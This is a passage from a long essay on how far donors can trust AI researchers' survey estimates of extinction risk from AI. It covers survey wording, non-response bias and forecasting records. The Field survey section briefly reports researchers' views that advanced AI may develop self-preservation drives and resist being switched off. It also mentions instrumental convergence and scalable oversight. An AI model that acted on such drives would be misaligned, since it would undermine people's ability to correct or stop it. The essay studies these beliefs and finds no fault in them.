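
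Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, discussed the other answers in a post on Slate Star Codex. Grace and her colleagues had shown the researchers a version of Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might pursue goals contrary to human ones. Seventy per cent agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 per cent ranked it among the field's most important problems. Sixty-three per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and just over 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

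However, 47 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 11 per cent wanted a lower one. Very little safety research existed in 2016, so a researcher could, without contradiction, want more of it and think that the next hour of an average colleague's time would do more good elsewhere.

Alexander wondered whether the researchers were like people who agree that money spent on luxuries could save poor people's lives but keep buying them anyway. He also suggested, more charitably, that they saw a possible problem but little point in working on it yet, much as some of his commenters had in 2015. But nobody asked the respondents to explain their answers, and it is quite possible that many had never connected the two thoughts.

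### Medians and means

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Grace and her colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They now asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

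Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would produce exactly these two figures, a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. If the last had said 20 per cent instead, the median would not have changed, but the mean would have fallen to 8.2 per cent. A median of 5 per cent is therefore compatible with a large minority giving much higher answers. IFLScience quotes the researchers as saying that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at around 10 per cent or higher. IFLScience itself called the 5 per cent figure a mean, though it is the median.

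Confusing medians with means also affects comparisons over time. Alexander compared the 2016 median of 5 per cent with a mean of 8 per cent among the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll, and thought the two results looked much alike.

A donor who defers to the researchers could adopt either the mean or the median of their answers. If she trusts them all equally and can't tell who is right, she should use the mean, just as someone drawing one of five numbers at random should expect their average. If she suspects that the highest answers are careless or come from people unusually preoccupied with the risk, the median reduces their influence. Both choices are defensible, but the mean is more than three times the median.

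### A probability and a greatest worry

A still larger survey seemed far more reassuring. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on more than 4,000 AI researchers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3 per cent of respondents gave an answer about existential risk.

The other survey's 5 per cent is a probability, while this 3 per cent is a share of people, so comparing them doesn't show whether researchers had become calmer or whether the two surveys roughly agree. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and is certain to flood the world with false information. Three of them could be most worried about extinction, and the other 97 about false information because they are sure it will happen. Both surveys would then be correct, and those 97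 would still hold a view of extinction that most people would find alarming. The 3 per cent could also come from 100 researchers who all think extinction practically impossible, if three of them named it because nothing else about AI bothered them.

The nearest equivalent in Grace's 2016 survey is the 5 per cent of researchers who ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field. That figure is about as small, and it also measures the share of people who put AI risk at or near the top of a list. The surveys therefore agree fairly well on comparable questions. Few researchers in either decade considered AI risk the main thing to worry about, which is strong evidence against the claim that the field is in a state of alarm.

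O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys of probabilities mask the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. They have a point, since a researcher with no view still has to enter a number. But their own question allowed each researcher only one worry, so it hid any others. The team read and sorted the thousands of answers by hand, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that they valued the answers as a picture of how researchers currently see the risks, not for any predictive power. The answers therefore don't give donors a value for *p*.

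Researchers who don't think mainly about extinction may still want AI to develop more slowly, for example because they worry about lost jobs or cyberattacks. Tech Brew (2025), describing what appears to be the same survey, reported that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These opinions about policy suggest unease, but they don't show how much respondents worry about extinction.

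### Wording

Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot, which survey researchers call a framing effect. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2062. They asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2139. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts were 77 years apart.

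The same respondents gave higher odds to an "intelligence explosion" when the question used that phrase than when it described one. Half of them gave at least roughly even odds that the argument for such an explosion was broadly correct. But the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence.

The questions about extinction have a similar problem. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three versions. One asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances in general, a second added "within the next 100 years", and a third asked only about disasters caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the first two and 10 per cent for the third. The first version covers every disaster that the third does, so the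 third's probability cannot be higher. Presumably mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to picture. This discrepancy is small beside the 77-year one, but it shows that respondents were not reporting a probability they had already worked out.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective and that asking them this way encourages the idea that AI threatens human existence.

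In October 2025, Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She pointed out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. All respondents also answered two kinds of question about extremely bad outcomes, and across four wordings the median never fell below 5 per cent. This is a good defence against the charge that one loaded sentence produced the result, but a weaker one against Dietterich's broader complaint, because all four wordings prompted people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that many of them might never have brought up.

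The most worrying evidence about wording comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. One group's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The same drop would turn a 5 per cent estimate into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replied that, to her knowledge, nobody had seen the effect more than once, and that a person who meant 0.0001 per cent and wanted a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She added that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not.

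Those are reasonable points, and the last is the strongest, because careful thought should have exposed a simple mistake with percentages. But they do not establish which format better reflects what people believe. Until someone repeats the experiment on AI researchers, a donor should treat the 5 per cent figure as a sign that these researchers do not consider extinction far-fetched, and should not rely on the exact number.

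### The people who did not answer

In 2023 about 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Non-response bias would distort the result if the other 85 per cent held different views. This could easily happen, because people who worry about AI risk are keener to fill in a survey about it than people who think the subject silly. At least one prominent sceptic, Dietterich, stayed away because of his opinions.

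Grace had tried to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. But women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have made the results look too reassuring.

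Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Few of them can have taken part to promote a cause, yet their median was also 5 per cent. This makes it hard to believe that an influx of AI-safety enthusiasts produced the headline figure, especially as only 10.3 per cent of all respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject.

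However, the same finding is a problem for anyone who wants to defer to these researchers, because someone who can barely remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines is not an expert in Huemer's sense. Grace has good evidence that ordinary AI researchers give the 5 per cent figure when asked, but it is less clear that many had arrived at it before they saw the question.

There is also a limit to how much non-response could have biased the results. If half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5 per cent chance, but only a quarter of non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 29 per cent. The median for the field would fall below 5 per cent, perhaps far below it, but more than one researcher in four would still see a substantial risk. Even if every non-respondent would have answered zero,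 nearly 1,400 published AI researchers gave a figure of 5 per cent or more, so no plausible amount of bias would make it true that no real expert took the danger seriously.

Critics have also questioned AI Impacts' interests. The group belongs to the same community as the organisations that warn about AI risk, and in 2022 Grace sent some invitations under MIRI's name. She replied that the choice of names and logos had not systematically affected the response rate, though she admitted she had not run a careful experiment. She also said that funding for such work was easy to find and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the donor.

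That answers a charge of cheating, but a more plausible charge is that each team's views shaped its questions. People who think extinction is the most important question about AI will naturally ask about it, while people who think the public debate exaggerates it, as O'Donovan's team did, will naturally ask an open question and see whether anyone mentions it. Both teams can be honest and still produce headlines that suit them. Grace's comparison of the two surveys favours her own, but her facts are relevant. She gives the rival survey's response rate as 4 per cent and says that O'Donovan's team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. Grace ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she was still describing its results as "coming soon".

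### Which experts

The choice of whom to ask changes the answer more than any of these difficulties. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 of the invited leaders and thinkers from that field and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The wording was close to that of the AI Impacts survey, and the 2100 deadline should if anything have lowered the figures. But the organisers had invited people who already thought existential risk was worth devoting their careers to.

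| Who answered | When | What the figure is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of the most-cited AI authors | 2013 | Mean probability of existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | 8% |
| 72 people from AGI conferences | 2012 | The same | 24% |
| 352 machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, given human-level AI | 5% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
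| Over 4,000 AI researchers | Published 2026 | Share who named existential risk as their greatest worry | 3% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The choice of whom to poll also affects forecasts of timing. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2057. AI Impacts noticed that this was later than in any comparable earlier survey, although the technology had advanced quickly in the meantime. Alexander attributed the difference to the earlier polls having included more people from AGI conferences. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the top-cited researchers had said 2050, ten years later than the AGI group.

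Other groups of experts rank the dangers differently. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, concentrated power and false information among the most important risks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that even among leading AI researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

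A donor might prefer the safety leaders because they have studied the question, or the machine-learning researchers because most of them have no stake in the answer being frightening. She has to choose before reading the surveys, because she can't use their results to decide which group to trust. The same problem arose with Anderson's scale of expertise, but here we can see that the choice changes the answer by a factor of five.

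Public statements avoid the problem, but they don't give a representative answer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. That is impressive as testimony, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues saw the statement and decided not to sign.

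### What deference would have recommended

By the end of 2016, AI researchers had no consensus on whether AI risk was serious or negligible. They also disagreed about timing. Some in Grace's survey were certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Most believed that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, if it came at all, and that the effects of advanced AI would probably be good or neutral. Popular Science had described the deeply worried researchers as an extreme minority. The later figure of 5 per cent supports this, if "deeply worried" means ranking the problem among the most important in the field. But most of the other 95 per cent thought that Russell had identified a real problem.

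On this part of the question, deferring to the experts gave effective altruists more reason for concern, though the people who recommended it usually expected the experts to calm them down. The programme in the earlier example saved 70,000 lives on average when the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent. If a donor had adopted the median estimate of 5 per cent, that figure would have risen to 350,000, and at the 2023 mean of 16.2 per cent it would have been about 1.1 million. A sceptic who had put the risk at one in a million would have had to multiply that estimate by 50,000 to match the median.

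The donor would be deferring selectively if she stopped there. Most of the researchers who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance thought work on the problem was worth less than other work in their field, and they were better placed than she was to know whether useful work was possible yet. If they were right, the programme might remove a millionth of the risk instead of a thousandth, and the estimate of 350,000 lives would fall to 350. But they had no special knowledge of how safety research compared with mosquito nets, and nearly half of them wanted society to do more of it. A donor who followed them on everything they knew about would probably have paid for a few more researchers to look into AI risk and kept most of her money where it was.

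If she had instead rejected the 5 per cent as a guess by people who had hardly considered the matter, she would also have had to discard their opinion that the work could wait.

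## Whether skill at building AI extends to judging its dangers

To judge AI risk, a donor needs some idea of what future AI systems will be able to do, how quickly they will improve, what goals they will have, and how companies and governments will respond. Someone can be an expert on one of these questions and a beginner on another, so the donor can trust AI researchers on some of them without trusting them on all.

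Researchers know most about what AI systems can do, because much of their work is finding out which methods succeed at which tasks. They also see progress at first hand. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 60 per cent of respondents said that their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17 per cent said the first half. But the speed of progress also depends on things outside their training, such as the economics of chips. Respondents thought that the falling cost of computing had mattered more than anything else to the past decade's progress.

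The goals of AI systems fall partly within machine-learning researchers' field. Anyone who has trained a system with rewards has probably seen a badly chosen reward produce strange behaviour. However, 61 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical system's choices. People who expect those reasons to stay hidden should be cautious about predicting the goals of far more capable systems.

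A degree in machine learning doesn't cover how institutions respond to AI, including how rival companies behave under pressure and whether a government would shut down a profitable system in time. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that the machine-learning researchers they surveyed may lack expertise in non-technical factors and in forecasting generally.

### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. To their surprise, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had plenty of practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

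Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers do not, because prices already reflect any useful public information. Long-term political forecasters are in about the same position. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose forecasts of distant events were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

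Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell which tasks the auditor is skilled at, and success at short-term tasks can make a professional overconfident about long-term ones.

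Building AI meets both conditions fairly well. A training run ends within hours or weeks, and a test score shows whether the latest change helped. Forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now meets neither. Nobody has made a hundred such forecasts and found out which were wrong. The feedback researchers do get may even mislead them, because they have worked for decades with AI systems that harmed hardly anyone, and weak systems would have been harmless whether or not powerful ones are dangerous.

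If experience in AI taught people to forecast its progress, veterans should give different forecasts from newcomers. In a 2023 survey, neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, although each comparison involved only about 200 people. The forecasts also depended on the format of the question more than skilled forecasts should. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates had the chance reaching 50 per cent in 34 years, while those who gave dates for fixed probabilities had it reaching 50 per cent in 17.

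Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a researcher can also reason about AI risk slowly, one premise at a time. But the median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the whole 2023 survey, which leaves little time for that. Kahneman and Klein's conditions count just as much against the people who were worried. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had reasoned at great length, but they had received no more feedback from real events than LeCun had. A donor also couldn't rely on how sure each man sounded, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

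### Trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Such people can do more harm than ordinary amateurs because the public has good reason to respect them for their other work.

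Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which can be answered only with evidence or skills from more than one field. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for example, you need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in only one of these who gives a confident answer is trespassing, usually without noticing.

AI risk is a hybridized question, so nearly everyone in the 2015 dispute was trespassing outside their expertise. An AI researcher who said that no machine would ever resist its owners was making a claim about goals and institutions as well as software. Bostrom, a philosopher, relied on assumptions about what learning systems would be able to do. Hawking had no special training in any of the relevant fields. By Ballantyne's standard, all of them had a reason to be less confident, and a donor who objects to Hawking's warning on these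 grounds should object to an engineer's reassurance too.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which is roughly how some AI researchers felt about the literature on superintelligence. Ballantyne accepts this defence in the case of astrology, but points out that people are quick to dismiss fields they have never studied. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, which is hard to believe when well-informed people still disagree.

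Ballantyne expects trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their field, to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over. Skills sometimes do, as an experiment from 1941 showed. Schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target, which refraction made appear to be somewhere else. Some had first heard an explanation of refraction, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. A physicist's habit of checking whether an argument holds together might carry over to AI risk in the same way. But Ballantyne notes that people whose skills transfer can still lack the other field's evidence. Hawking, for example, could test Bostrom's logic without knowing whether anyone could build the machine Bostrom described.

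One honest way to judge a question outside one's own field is to learn enough of the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he studied neuroscience to judge what it implied about free will. Someone with less time can make conditional claims, such as "if a machine far more capable than people had a badly chosen goal, it would be hard to stop", and leave others to judge whether the condition will be met. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people who judge questions outside their field have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know when and to whom they should defer.

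Ballantyne also thinks it can be fine to investigate a question outside one's competence even when it would be wrong to hold a confident opinion about it. This helps a donor, because funding research into AI risk is a way of investigating it. She needs to think the danger is plausible enough to look into, which she can do without being confident that it is real.

### How much researchers knew about the worry

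A researcher would need to know roughly what is in the literature on AI risk to claim that it contains nothing useful. Severin Field tested whether researchers had this knowledge for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI-safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship programme as Field.

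Field found that answers tended to cluster into two outlooks. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as more like an uncontrollable agent. They tended to think that it will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should worry about it.

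Forty-three per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The respondents therefore don't divide neatly into two camps. Holding both views is reasonable, and close to a position Scott Alexander had thought both sides could accept.

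Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. It explains why the paperclip machine would be dangerous without hating anyone. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of the term, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which overstates their ignorance. A third had at most heard of the "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests.

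The people least familiar with the research were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

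That may be right, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The safety researchers alone could have produced much of that correlation, because they knew the terms and hardly any of them can have thought the risks overstated. Their average agreement with that statement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics. Many respondents must also have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

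### Whether worry comes before study

Even a strong correlation would not show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it. Similarly, biblical scholars are more religious than average, but few people would take that as proof that the evidence favours religion.

If ignorance keeps researchers calm, then explaining the argument to them should make them less calm. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including an essay by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention human extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the ignorance theory, but not strong evidence, because only 87 people got that far in the survey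 and five minutes of reading can't be expected to overturn a professional outlook.

The larger survey has the same problem. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, against 5 per cent among those who had thought little. Grace and her colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned. One of their tables shows a much wider gap on a related question, with 71 per cent of the first group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, against 34 per cent of the second. But in another table, the median answer to that question among people who had thought more is 5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the 71 per cent, so a donor should not rely on the wider gap.

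A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave its 169 participants much longer to learn the arguments. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two sides discussed such questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

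Superforecasters are not AI researchers, and some may have lacked the technical background to appreciate what the AI experts told them. But after four months they must have known the case for AI risk, and they still put the probability at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. Knowledge of AI does not explain most of that gap either, because the experts on nuclear and biological risks, who had no special expertise in AI, gave 2 per cent.

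Each explanation is probably true of some people. A donor could reasonably discount the opinion of a researcher who had clearly never encountered the argument, but Field's results don't justify assuming that a sceptic would change his mind if he read more.

### What builders know

Researchers can reverse Field's argument and attribute the worry to a lack of knowledge, since the most concerned people in his survey knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. In 2023, 55 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

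If AI risk depends on a particular kind of system, the people who build systems are the best judges of whether that kind is plausible. Being able to describe a machine doesn't mean anyone could build it. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, has a single final goal that its designers specified, and it pursues that goal with perfect consistency. Someone who trains neural networks for a living may reply that nobody writes goals into them, that training produces a jumble of habits, and that the danger comes from a feature no real system has. A philosopher cannot answer that objection by reasoning more carefully about the imaginary machine. A donor should take specific objections like this very seriously.

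But this knowledge is about the methods that researchers already use. Field asked whether existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Only 27 per cent of respondents agreed. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 2.4 among academics, 2.3 among people in industry and 3.6 among safety researchers. So most builders were not willing to say that the dangerous systems would come from methods they knew. If those systems will need methods that nobody has invented, today's builders have much less authority to say what the systems will be like. A sceptic who argues that AGI is far off because current methods will not reach it cannot easily also argue that it will be safe because current methods produce no dangerous goals.

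### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Field used, opens with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both atomic bombs and nuclear power stations depend.

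The story shows the risk of relying on an expert's statement that something is impossible. Rutherford understood the technology of his day as well as anyone, but he was wrong because nobody had yet thought of a necessary idea. It would be rash to treat a consensus that superintelligence is remote as a guarantee.

However, one chosen case can't show how often experts are wrong. To find that out, you would have to collect all the occasions on which leading scientists called something impossible and count how many turned out to be possible. People rarely retell the stories of experts who were right, such as those who dismissed perpetual-motion machines. Even if experts were nearly always right, history would still contain a mistake like Rutherford's, so finding one should barely change a donor's estimate of their reliability. Szilárd was also a physicist, so this was a case of one expert seeing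 further than another, and in 1933 a layperson had no obvious way to tell which of them to believe.

Rutherford's mistake was also about what was feasible. He was not judging how dangerous a chain reaction would be or how governments would use one.

### Scoring the forecasts

Some of the deadlines in AI researchers' predictions have now passed. Oren Etzioni published his poll in September 2016, so the ten years in his earliest answer option ended in September 2026. None of the 80 fellows had chosen that option, and they were right. AI had overtaken people at some kinds of mathematics by then, but it did not meet the standard in Bostrom's definition, which is being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

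The fellows got that right, but it was an easy prediction. Bostrom took late dates seriously too, so the outcome doesn't favour Etzioni's view over his. Because the poll didn't record how likely each fellow thought an early arrival was, nobody can tell whether a fellow's answer reflected good judgement or luck. The six fellows who chose 10 to 25 years could still be proved right, since that period runs until 2041.

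Researchers did worse on mathematics. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve one of a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do this, so they must have expected the mathematics in the 2040s or later. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof may not strictly meet the milestone, which rules out human help, but the respondents clearly did not expect anything like it within three years.

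The Forecasting Research Institute put a looser version of the question to a standing panel of experts it had set up in 2025. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel was right to think it likely, but few of its members can have expected it so soon.

One spectacular case doesn't show that researchers always underestimate AI, just as Rutherford's mistake doesn't discredit all physicists. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates, which suggests they found the 2016 forecasts for those tasks too optimistic.

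The fairest test so far is the 2022 tournament, because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by then. The settled questions about AI included four benchmarks. Three were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI reached in July 2025.

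| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given in 2022 to AI's actual result in mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The same for general knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The same for reading long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| The same for Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Median probability, in 2022, of human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

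Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent evidence, because all of them depended on whether AI would improve quickly, and someone who was wrong about that would have been wrong four times. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the outcomes were about 3 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, you could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give about 65. The experts have earned some extra trust about the pace of AI, but how much depends on where between 3 and 65 the right figure lies.

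On the full set of 38 questions, the experts lost their advantage, and the groups were about equally accurate. Experts can evidently be too optimistic about a technology as well as too pessimistic, as these were about green technology, for instance. Their median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, also far too high but closer.

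Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This fits Kahneman and Klein's expectation that simple formulas will beat human judgement wherever the cues are weak. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to poll researchers instead of quoting one or two.

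### The panel in 2026

The Institute's panel has since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round of questions from April and May. In one, panelists predicted where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-point scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

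Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 8, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same, at 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. Over the previous nine months, among people who answered both times, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. The superforecasters, who had better general forecasting records, had moved towards the experts, as you would expect if the experts had been closer to right about AI's progress.

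The experts still did not think human-level AI was imminent. Their median forecast was that by 2050 most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a strong professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The Riemann proof came six months later, and the forecast date will quite possibly move earlier again in the next round.

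None of this measures danger, because a technology could reach level 10 by curing every disease or by killing everyone. Two people who agree on the level may disagree completely about which outcome is more likely.

### From capabilities to extinction

The experts' better record on AI gives little reason to prefer their estimate of 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. People who forecast the near future well were about as worried about extinction as people who forecast it badly.

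Even good forecasts of capabilities would not settle the matter. The probability that AI causes extinction this century is roughly the probability that someone builds extremely capable AI, multiplied by the probability that such AI would then kill everyone. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 per cent by giving the first a 25 per cent chance and the second about 1.5 per cent (both invented figures). If the progress of the past few years then convinced him that extremely capable AI was certain to arrive, his estimate would rise fourfold to about 1.5 per cent, still only half the experts' figure. To go higher, he would have to raise the second probability, which depends on the goals of such systems and whether people could control them. Test scores and Olympiad medals provide very little evidence about either.

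Some of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The answer will be more evidence about the first probability.

Waiting until 2100 to see whether humanity survives would not help much either. Survival would be only weak evidence that the experts' 3 per cent was too high, because it had a 97 per cent chance on their estimate and a 99.62 per cent chance on the superforecasters'. It would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. A donor who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would, after more than 70 years, be 51 per cent confident in the lower one.

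## How researchers' incentives affect their testimony

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had incentives to share their best arguments. An AI researcher speaking to a journalist has other concerns, such as future funding and what colleagues will think. Between 2014 and 2016, people who worried about AI risk cited such concerns to explain why so many researchers seemed calm. Sceptics replied that the people warning about the risk made their living from doing so.

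### Reasons to play the danger down

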